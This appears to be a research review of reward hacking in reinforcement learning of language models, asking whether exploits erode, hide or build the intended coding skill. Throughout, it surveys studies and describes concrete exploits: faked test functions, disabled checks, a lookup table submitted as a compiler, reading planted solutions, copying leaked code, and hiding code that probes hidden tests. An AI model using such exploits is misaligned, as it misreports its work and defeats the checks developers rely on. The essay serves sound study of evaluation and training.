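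The results in *Countdown-Code* fit this fairly well. The paper tested inoculation with a variant in which hacking depended on one sentence in the prompt. True reward was low early in training but later partly recovered. Since the model hacked almost constantly under the training prompt, the recovered true reward presumably comes from evaluations without that prompt. If so, the model could still solve a fair number of problems as soon as it was no longer asked to cheat, despite having had almost no honest practice, which looks like masking. But true reward did not catch up with the runs that used penalties or clean finetuning data, as one would expect if the model had also missed some learning.

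Inoculation was less reliable on LeetCode. *Steering RL Training* tried several prompts, from "write a solution that passes the evaluation tests" to a full description of the loophole. Some of the resulting models rarely hacked in testing, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the request to pass the tests with the description of the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. This may be because the description led the model to the exploit sooner and left less time for honest practice. Comparing when hacking began in each run would help to check this.

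The best-known use of the method is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to the *Steering RL Training* post, the paper showed that inoculation kept reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour in a large model, but did not cover performance after training. It therefore doesn't show how inoculation affects the skill being trained.

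### Retraining a hacked model on a sound reward

If a model that learned to hack its reward still has the intended skill, training it on a sound reward should restore its performance quickly. If the skill has eroded, or the model never learned it, retraining should take about as long as learning the skill the first time.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competitive programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests. The model could defeat these tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program before a test could fail, or tampering with the test configuration. A complete set of tests, not used in training, gave the true reward.

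The true pass rate rose to 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacking rose to about 65% of responses. Masking could account for most of that fall. If the model had kept all its skill and hacks had replaced a random 65% of its attempts, the pass rate would have fallen to 0.17 (0.35 × 0.49). A version of the model that was already hacking had a coding accuracy of 0.61 in a separate test without an evaluator to exploit. That test isn't directly comparable with the others, but it shows that the model could still program.

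At about step 180, when 40% of responses were hacks, the researchers made copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. For one copy, the reward was based on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. The share of responses that honestly solved the problem recovered towards 49%, roughly its earlier peak.

Most of the fall in hacking happened in the first 20 steps, which shows that the habit was easy to remove. The recovery in solving is the evidence that bears on the skill. It took place within 80 steps, compared with about 100 for the original climb to the peak. If most of the recovery also came in the first 20 steps, the model hardly had time to relearn competitive programming and must have kept the skill throughout. If it took most of the 80 steps, relearning is a serious possibility, because training on the complete tests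 also teaches the model to program.

Training both the original model and the hacked one on the complete tests would show whether the hacked model had kept a skill that it wasn't using. Improving much faster than the original would mean that it had. If it improved at the same pace, it would have gained nothing lasting from its earlier training. If it improved more slowly, hacking would have damaged its ability to learn, which would be a worse result than any in the experiments so far.

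An easier check is to look at another of the copies, which was trained on random rewards. Its hacking rate also dropped, to between 4 and 7%. Random rewards can't teach programming, although they may bring out what a model already knows. If honest solutions became common again in this copy too, relearning could not be the reason.

Partial repairs did not work. In three other copies of the model, the researchers blocked two of the exploits and left the third open. Sixty steps later, the copies were using the remaining exploit in 49 to 61% of their responses. A developer who fixes only the currently popular loophole may therefore see hacking dip and then return, with no lasting gain in honest practice.

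The model could also still hack after training on the sound reward. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers put it back on the faulty ones, and hacking passed 25% of responses in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The rise was faster partly because 3% of responses were still hacks, so the model didn't have to rediscover the exploits before the reward could reinforce them. Even so, sound training had mostly reduced how often the model hacked and left it well able to do so, much as hacking seems to have made it write real solutions less often while leaving most of its programming skill intact.

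## Whether exploiting a reward takes skill or builds it

One of the two rival hypotheses is that exploits depend on the skill being trained. This could mean that a model needs some of the skill before it can use a loophole, that practicing the intended task makes it better at exploiting, or that learning the exploit teaches it something useful for the task. If exploits only require the skill, hacking could still erode it, but the model would then tend to lose its ability to exploit. Hacking would build the skill only if learning the exploit teaches the model something useful for the task.

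### How much skill an exploit takes

Writing a fake run_tests() takes little skill, because the function needs only the right name and a body that checks nothing. Qwen3-4B learned this exploit even though it could solve few of the LeetCode problems.

The models that Wu and Tang trained first wrote fake tests that contained real checks. Such a test passes only if it agrees with the solution, so the model must at least be able to predict what its own code returns. Training later replaced this exploit with tests that only print a message, which take almost no programming skill to write.

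Models exploited the number game in *Countdown-Code* in two quite different ways. In all of its hacks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target to a number it could reach, and in about 7% it changed the input numbers too. Changing the target still requires working out what an expression equals, but not searching for one that equals the original target. In nearly all of its hacks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the check, which requires no arithmetic.

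The smaller model therefore used the exploit that takes more of the intended skill. Size may not be the reason, because the two models were also trained differently. The 3B model had only reinforcement learning, while the 7B model was first finetuned on responses from o4-mini, some of which tampered with the check. The paper suggests that these examples taught the 7B model a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. Finetuning the 3B model on the same responses and recording which exploit it then used would help show whether size or finetuning explains the difference.

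In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make exploits harder. They trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks, including a set designed so that no single exploit would work on every task. Both models still found one that did, by making every test command report success. It had not become the most common exploit by the end of training, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run.

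| Model | Exploit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | Replaces the tests with ones that check little or nothing | The name of the test function |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, early in training | Writes tests with real checks | A solution that agrees with those tests |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, later | Writes tests that only print a message | Nothing specific to the problem |
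| Qwen2.5-3B, number game | Changes the target | Working out the value of an expression |
| Qwen2.5-7B, number game | Disables the check | Nothing specific to the problem |
| GPT-OSS-120B, varied tasks | Overwrites tests, or reads and returns the expected outputs | Finding the tests or outputs |
| Kimi K2.5, varied tasks | Hard-codes the expected outputs | Finding or working out the outputs |

The many-problem model suggests why exploits might come to need less skill during training. An exploit that depends on a problem's details gains probability only on problems where the model being trained gets those details right. That model may therefore need competence to find an exploit but not to keep using it, in which case losing the skill would not stop the hacking.

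### Able to exploit, or ready to

Finding an exploit seems to take some ability. In the programming runs by Beigi and colleagues, the final hacking rate rose with model size, from 8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. But size alone doesn't determine how readily a model hacks.

The non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, which ranged from trivial to hard for the best open models. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from a faulty verifier and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because part of it came from genuine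 attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

The researchers then finetuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited the loophole about 25% of the time, and Qwen3-32B less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but the smaller one was much readier to use them. EleutherAI suspects that this difference in readiness also explains why the Qwen3 models were slow to hack in reinforcement learning. (It reports no matching reinforcement learning run for GPT-OSS.)

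Exploiting these problems still took a minimum level of competence. Qwen3-4B missed many kinds of exploit in them, and its honest solutions tended to fail on edge cases. The same model easily exploited the LeetCode loophole, so the minimum depends on the exploit.

How readily a model family learns to hack also varies between experiments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom finetuned models on invented documents describing three exploits, then trained them on programming problems where those exploits worked. Both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models did not, the reverse of what EleutherAI's results would suggest. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned them in most runs, even though the prompt also included a request not to use them. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, GPT-OSS-120B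 found its first exploits fairly easily without any description.

Competence can also make a model settle for an exploit too early. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. In these games, the reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, for example, an agent can collect reward by stepping on and off a single tile instead of completing laps. Training widened the gap between reward and hidden score across model sizes. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models could already collect some reward at the start, so they kept repeating the same behavior before they had found anything better.

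### Does honest practice improve the exploit?

Wu and Tang's models tried to hack and failed, then made mostly honest attempts for about 15 steps, then hacked successfully. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned more about what a passable output looks like from the middle stage.

However, the exploit that worked does not use this knowledge, because a test that only prints a message accepts any solution. Better programming should have helped most with the earlier exploit, where a solution had to pass real checks, but the models abandoned that exploit. A simpler explanation is that a few rollouts happened to print a message instead of checking anything and earned the full reward, and GRPO then reinforced them. This could have happened without any honest phase.

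The experiment that limited how many correct rollouts counted is also evidence against the suggestion that the exploit depends on honest practice. Successful hacking began sooner when the limit was tighter, but less practice should have delayed it. The exploit could still depend on honest practice if a little is enough.

To show that practice helps, researchers would need a control without it. They could make two copies of the model at step 10 and train each for another 15 steps, with every exploit removed from the updates. One copy would practise programming, and the other would get the same number of updates on an unrelated task. The researchers would then reopen the loophole and compare how often each copy's attempted exploits succeed. How quickly hacking takes over would be a misleading measure, because practice also raises the reward from honest solutions, which delays hacking. Both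 copies would also need to be about equally likely to write a test that only prints, since otherwise one would have a head start.

### Judging solutions and predicting the tests

Beigi and colleagues studied what a model learns before it starts to hack. They showed their model some programming tasks with submitted solutions, and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass those tests despite being wrong. Two AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4.

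The model's score for judging correctness passed 0.25 at about step 27, its score for predicting the tests at about step 47, and its score for explaining the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. The true pass rate rose until about step 100, so for much of this time the model was getting better at programming and at judging solutions at the same time.

At about step 180, when the combined score was 0.74, the researchers continued training copies of the model on different rewards. The score ended at 0.78 with the loopholes still open, and at 0.73 with hardened tests that blocked all three known exploits. With random rewards, it fell to about 0.15, which the paper treats as the baseline for an honest model. The ability therefore lasted without successful exploits to reinforce it, as long as the reward was meaningful. The hardened tests were still incomplete,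 so predicting what they would miss may have remained useful. Random rewards could also have made the model's answers vaguer in general, although the score did not fall below the baseline.

Judging whether a solution is correct is arguably part of the programming skill being trained, because a programmer who can tell that a solution is wrong has a better chance of fixing it. Predicting what a weak set of tests will accept is useful for writing better tests, but a model doesn't need it to solve LeetCode problems.

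There is some evidence that learning to judge answers helps a model produce them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own answers were correct. The solving columns give average accuracy over six benchmarks, and the judging columns give accuracy in judging solutions written by another model.

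| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as accurately as models trained to solve them, but training to solve did not reliably improve judging. So if hacking taught a model to judge solutions, it might also help with the intended task.

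It isn't clear that Beigi and colleagues' model became better at judging whether a solution is correct. Their grading rewards clear and specific answers, and the graders were told not to use the real test results, so a higher grade need not mean a more accurate judgement. A more informative measure is how often the model acknowledged that the output was wrong when it reasoned about a fixed set of hacks. This rose from 11% of cases at step 40 to 74% at step 200. But every solution in that set was wrong, so a model that had become more likely to call any solution wrong would show the same rise. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and rewarding only correct judgements, which a hacked run doesn't directly reward.

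Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, but coding accuracy in a test without an evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a pattern associated with coding success reduced that accuracy to 0.44. The model's ability to exploit the tests was therefore largely separate from its ability to write programs. This counts against the idea that hacking builds programming skill, at least in this model, but it also suggests that hacking need not damage that skill.

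### What practice at exploits teaches

Training on exploits may largely teach models to use abilities they already have. EleutherAI found that finetuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted to. But in a few cases, a model found a kind of exploit only after finetuning.

A follow-up, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, tracked GPT-OSS-20B as it learned from examples of exploits. More complicated exploits generally appeared later, and the early ones looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later one, this was true of only 32 of 192. This seems to conflict with Beigi and colleagues' finding that reasoning about exploits comes before hacking, but they dated hacking from when it reached 25% of responses. A model could stumble on a few exploits well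 before that, then learn to describe what it was doing as they became common. (EleutherAI also used finetuning, so the order may differ in reinforcement learning.)

Even skill at exploiting rewards may not generalize very well. After training, Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked more often in unfamiliar environments and sometimes found new exploits there. But they often tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, even when a little exploration would have revealed a better one. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a set of particular tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

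None of these experiments directly tests whether exploiting improves the intended skill. Researchers could test this by training a model on programming problems where only exploits earn reward, then closing the loophole and comparing the model's score with its score before training. Honest solutions would earn no reward, so any improvement would have to come from the exploits or from a general effect of training. Training a copy on random rewards would measure the general effect. If the first model improved more than the copy, $c$ would be negative in the many-problem model.

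### When the skill can grow beside the exploit

A model can keep improving at a skill while learning an exploit that teaches it nothing useful, provided that honest work still earns reward. The 2026 conference paper *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit four "vulnerability games" while their standard task scores sometimes held steady or improved. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the games, which differ in how much the exploit interferes with the task.

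In the self-grading game, a model answers a question and reports whether its answer is correct. When audits are rare, it learns to claim success every time. It still has to answer the question, so it can keep getting better at answering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim of success earns 1 point unless an audit exposes it as false, and that audits cover 10% of answers. A right answer then earns 1 point on average and a wrong one 0.9, so the reward still favors solving the problem, but only weakly. By the rule in *Rate or Fate?*, the model could eventually learn the task completely, but slowly. With no audits, right and wrong answers would earn the same, so the reward would not encourage the model to get better at answering.

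The tampering game is closer to the fake run_tests(). The model submits code in a record that also contains a score field, and it learns to change the score. If the altered score determines the reward, writing better code doesn't increase the reward. The task score might hold up for a while, but training on that reward no longer improves it.

In the other two games, a rising score may not mean a growing skill. In one, a model trained on harmful and harmless requests written in different styles learns to behave safely only when the style resembles a test. Its score on test-like requests can rise even though it hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests in general. The other game rewards summaries for sharing words with a reference text. Good summaries share many of those words, so skill and reward can rise together at first, but copying can also raise the reward. If the standard score is also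 based on shared words, it doesn't distinguish skill from copying.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with an exact true reward. The model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program works out which features of the request mattered. After initial finetuning, the model's explanations scored 0.731 on policies not used in training. Another 150 steps of training with the exact reward raised the score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

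The researchers then trained the model with flawed verifiers. For each, they had already measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations.

| What the verifier rewards | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The right features, but without distinguishing some similar ones | 3% | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Any set of features sufficient for the decision | 21% | 0.667 |
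| Only the right decision | 50% | 0.714 |

The verifier that confused similar features still ranked explanations almost correctly, and the model kept improving. The one that accepted any sufficient set encouraged padding, because citing extra features never lowered the reward. The one that checked only the decision gave every rollout full reward almost immediately, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. That model's final score is close to where it started and well below those of the exact-reward runs, so it seems to have missed learning it could have gained.

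The padded explanations are harder to classify. The true score fell below its starting level, but a model that cites eight features when three matter may still be able to identify those three. Asking it to name only the features that decided the case would show whether the padding had eroded its skill or only hidden it. Arunkumar and colleagues found some damage from this verifier in all ten replication runs. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but its size varied too much to be predicted from the verifier's error rate.

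## What evaluations of coding agents show

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with the loopholes removed, so they have no control to compare it with. They usually don't have an earlier version from the same training run either, and they rarely know how much of the model's reward came from exploits. They can still test the finished model to see how often it exploits flaws in the scoring and how well its work holds up against checks it couldn't see, but neither result directly measures lost skill. Some evaluations also close a loophole or change the instructions while keeping the model the same, which gives better evidence about whether the model lost skill.

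### Visible and hidden tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Suppose a developer asks one to write a database and gives it tests that check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results one at a time. Hidden tests then run queries that combine these features, as the specification also requires. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

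$$\Delta = s_{visible} - s_{hidden}.$$

SpecBench has 30 tasks. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, and the largest is an operating system kernel. Their reference solutions are about 1,500 and 110,000 lines long. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode running several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Each agent revised its program many times, and a search procedure chose which version to work on next.

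Most agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests and much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although the relationship was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

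One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, and submitted the table as its compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

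This is an unusually clear case of masking. Codex scored 0% on the hidden tests using a model that had already written a compiler that scored 43%, and the model's weights had not changed in between.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote components that each passed their own tests but didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns created by a join.

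### Why the gap doesn't measure lost skill

Zhao and colleagues count the broken database as reward hacking because it passed the visible tests without meeting the specification. But an honest programmer of limited ability might have written the same code. When nearly every visible score is close to 100%, the gap between visible and hidden scores is roughly the failure rate on the hidden tests, whatever caused the failures.

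The gap can also widen when models are not being trained, so their skill cannot be eroding. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, three frontier models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The gap between success on an isolated speed test and success in a realistic workload grew from 26.4 points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100.

Adding visible tests that combined features helped show whether agents lacked skill or feedback. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do the work once the tests required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combined features were too hard for the agents in those cases.

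Stronger models also had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Nearly all the models had similar visible scores, so the smaller gaps mostly reflect that stronger models passed more hidden tests. They would do so even if every model were equally inclined to exploit the visible tests.

Their measure of strength is weak too. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which they call a coarse proxy. A model can know a lot of law and biology without being good at building databases. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, includes MMLU in its discussion of older tests that no longer separate strong models well. The models also came from different developers and differed in size and training, so a trend across them can't show how hacking affected any one model's skill.

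### A change in propensity

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scored success and exploits separately for 13 models. The tasks involve several steps, such as finding particular records in a large log file, and offer shortcuts like those in ordinary evaluations. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to the log and copied them, which counted as both a success and an exploit.

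The table shows four of the models. The harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but had the same loopholes.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two DeepSeek models have the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by finetuning on examples, and R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Thaman considers the difference in exploit rates strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, but notes that the whole later stage of training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning.

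The 13.3-point difference is in propensity, meaning how readily a model uses an exploit, and doesn't measure lost skill. R1-Zero's training didn't start from V3, so V3's score can't serve as a baseline from before that training. V3 isn't a control either, because it didn't go through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes removed. Thaman tested finished models, so the results don't show how much of R1-Zero's training reward came from exploits.

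The success rates don't show which model solves more tasks without exploits, because a successful run may include one. R1-Zero solved 81.2% of the tasks without exploits if none of its successful runs included one, but only 67.3% if every run with an exploit succeeded. V3's rate must lie between 77.2% and 77.8%, so either model could have the higher rate. Across all 13 models, exploit rates and success rates are only weakly correlated (0.26, calculated from the published figures).

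In the experiment most useful for judging skill, Thaman made the exploits harder to use by restricting file access, protecting the grading code and checking each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across all models and tasks, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the models had been using exploits to pass tasks they couldn't do, success could have fallen by several points. Without the file of answers, o3 solved the log task without an exploit.

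This suggests that the exploits mostly hid ability the models already had. The evidence is incomplete, though, because some exploits probably never counted as successes. R1-Zero once submitted an empty file instead of a machine-learning model and made up the model's performance figures. Preventing that exploit wouldn't lower the success rate even if R1-Zero couldn't do the task. R1-Zero's success rate under the stricter conditions would be more informative than an average over all the models.

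### Tasks that can't be solved honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the specification. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 when the specification calls for 2. Any program that passes must have cheated, so no judge is needed to identify cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks made by altering SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, but only 2.9% of similarly altered programming-contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the software tasks, which is the reverse of the SpecBench trend. The two results are compatible because a more capable model can pass more of SpecBench's hidden tests by doing better work, but it can pass an impossible task only by finding a way to cheat.

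These impossible tasks can't measure honest skill, but the researchers also tested models on the original, solvable versions under different instructions. With a loose instruction, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible contest problems. When instructed to stop and report any flawed tests, it cheated on 1%. Scores on the original problems did not differ statistically significantly between prompts. A model's cheating rate can therefore change greatly without a detectable change in how well it programs.

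A closed-loophole test can underestimate skill if closing the loophole also removes legitimate help. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the test files nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on ordinary, solvable tasks. Scores recovered when the models could read the tests but not change them, so the models had probably been using the tests on these tasks to work out what was required rather than to cheat.

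### Do hidden tests catch hacks?

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 hard contest problems, most of which had an honest solution that the tests would accept. Agents could read and edit most of the tests, but the researchers kept the rest hidden. The researchers also checked for edited test files, had AI judges read the code, and reviewed suspicious cases themselves. This let them check how well hidden tests detect hacking.

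Fourteen submissions from Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three used rules of thumb that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three programs, all from Claude Code, also used rules of thumb but passed every test, because the hidden tests didn't cover the inputs on which they would fail.

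In one run, Gemini changed the test script, which the researchers counted as a hack, but its solution was correct even by the original script. A model that hacks a task may therefore still be able to do it.

Hacking was uncommon on problems with sound tests. The researchers found hard-coded answers or edited tests in 0.7% of Codex's submissions, 2.1% of Claude Code's and 0.7% of Gemini's. Hacking was much more common on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contained mistakes, where it was sometimes almost the only way to pass.

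### The newest models

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested more recent models on 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder named "admin" and recorded whether the agent opened them. This check automatically catches every use of the planted files but misses any other exploit.

The researchers varied how much they told the agents. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened the planted files under three of the five conditions.

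| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unspecified hacks | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Some of the access in the first column may have been ordinary exploration. A note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. After reading one solution, Claude Opus 5 said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The figures therefore don't show how often a model needed the solution.

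For three of the models, the last column is close to a closed-loophole test. Comparing the number of tasks they solved there with the number they solved without a warning would help show how much their scores depended on the planted files. Roth and colleagues have released records of 2,225 runs, which should make this comparison possible.

They also ran all the models except Gemini on two older benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The four models cheated on 78 to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four in the command-line tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench. So a model doesn't have one general hacking rate that researchers could compare with its skill.

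### Hacking inside a larger training run

Tests of finished models can't show how much of the training reward came from exploits. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports figures collected during training. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters on a mixture of office work, command-line tasks, bug fixing and, in an environment called CodeWorld, adding features to existing software.

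In one early mixed-training run, the model found copies of the code it was supposed to write in places such as build folders and package caches. It did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward (the hacked share).

Together, the two figures limit how often honest work could have succeeded. Rewarded exploits made up 42.84% of rewarded rollouts and at most 12.33% of all rollouts, so at most $12.33/0.4284 = 28.8\%$ of rollouts earned any reward, and at most 16.5% earned it honestly. A random sample of all rollouts would have contained exploits in about one in eight, well below their share of the rewarded rollouts.

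The researchers removed the leaked code, including the parts of the projects' version histories that contained solutions, and protected the test files from changes. They don't report the model's skill before and after these repairs, so the results don't show whether the early hacking had eroded it.

The final models improved on their starting points. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 50.3% to 54.2% of tests passed on FeatureBench, a benchmark of feature development, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1.9 to 9.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, it rose from 70.2% to 79.0%, with an interval of 5.8 to 11.8 points. The final models presumably trained after the leaks were repaired, so the weak FeatureBench result isn't evidence that the leaks did damage. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

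#### When the model stopped using its tools correctly

Another failure in the same project looks more like erosion. For the office tasks, an AI judge gave high marks without properly checking whether the model's tool calls (structured commands, such as one that opens an email) were valid. At training step 93, one rollout received full marks even though the system had rejected 90 badly formatted calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office rollouts contained rejected calls, as did 94.3% of their turns.

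In one published example, the system rejected a malformed call and specified the correct format, but the model repeatedly failed to fix it. Masking is a poor explanation because the malformed calls earned no reward and the model seemed to be trying to correct them. It had apparently become worse at formatting calls, which it could do before.

The skill is narrow, however, and lenient marking may not have been the only cause. The researchers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a penalty for malformed calls, but performance collapsed again, and then a third time after a restart with shorter rollouts. Training became stable only when the first malformed call ended the rollout with no reward. In a separate experiment, tool use also broke down when each update covered only one type of task, so unstable training may have contributed. Because the researchers always went back to an earlier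 checkpoint, they didn't learn how quickly the damaged model would have recovered.

### How to score a run in which the model cheated

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, in its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

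The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for judging the work the model delivers, but it is likely to underestimate skill because it assumes the model couldn't have solved any of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success assumes the model could have solved all of them. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated treats the remaining tasks as representative, and it left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

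METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Repeating the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would give a better estimate, because the model could then pass only by solving them.

Evaluators who missed the cheating would overestimate the model's capability. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes long-task runs that appeared successful but in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

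### Rising ability and missing gains

Coding ability kept rising while these reports of hacking appeared. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By June 2026, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, even when all detected cheating was counted as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

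The fourfold increase is approximate because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly and METR updated its tasks between the two measurements. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that models had nearly saturated the updated set, leaving few tasks hard enough to measure further progress. Still, an increase that remains when cheating is counted as failure is better evidence of skill than a rise in ordinary pass rates.

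OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, also rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise could come from exploits or from solutions the models had already seen.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer informative about this question. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have entered training data. The five frontier models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored between 93.4% and 97.0%, which leaves little room to detect progress or decline. Zhang and colleagues also caught models copying fixes from the projects' version histories during this test. A high score could therefore reflect memory or copying as well as skill.

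Together, these results rule out wholesale erosion of coding ability at the hacking rates observed so far. Newer models complete much longer tasks even when detected cheating counts as failure, which should not happen if reward hacking were destroying most of their ability. Improvements elsewhere could still hide a smaller loss, or one confined to a particular skill.

The trend is even less informative about how much learning was forgone, because a model can improve and still fall well short of what it would have achieved in training without reward hacking. Newer models also differ in initial training, data and size, and any of these differences could raise their scores enough to hide the loss.

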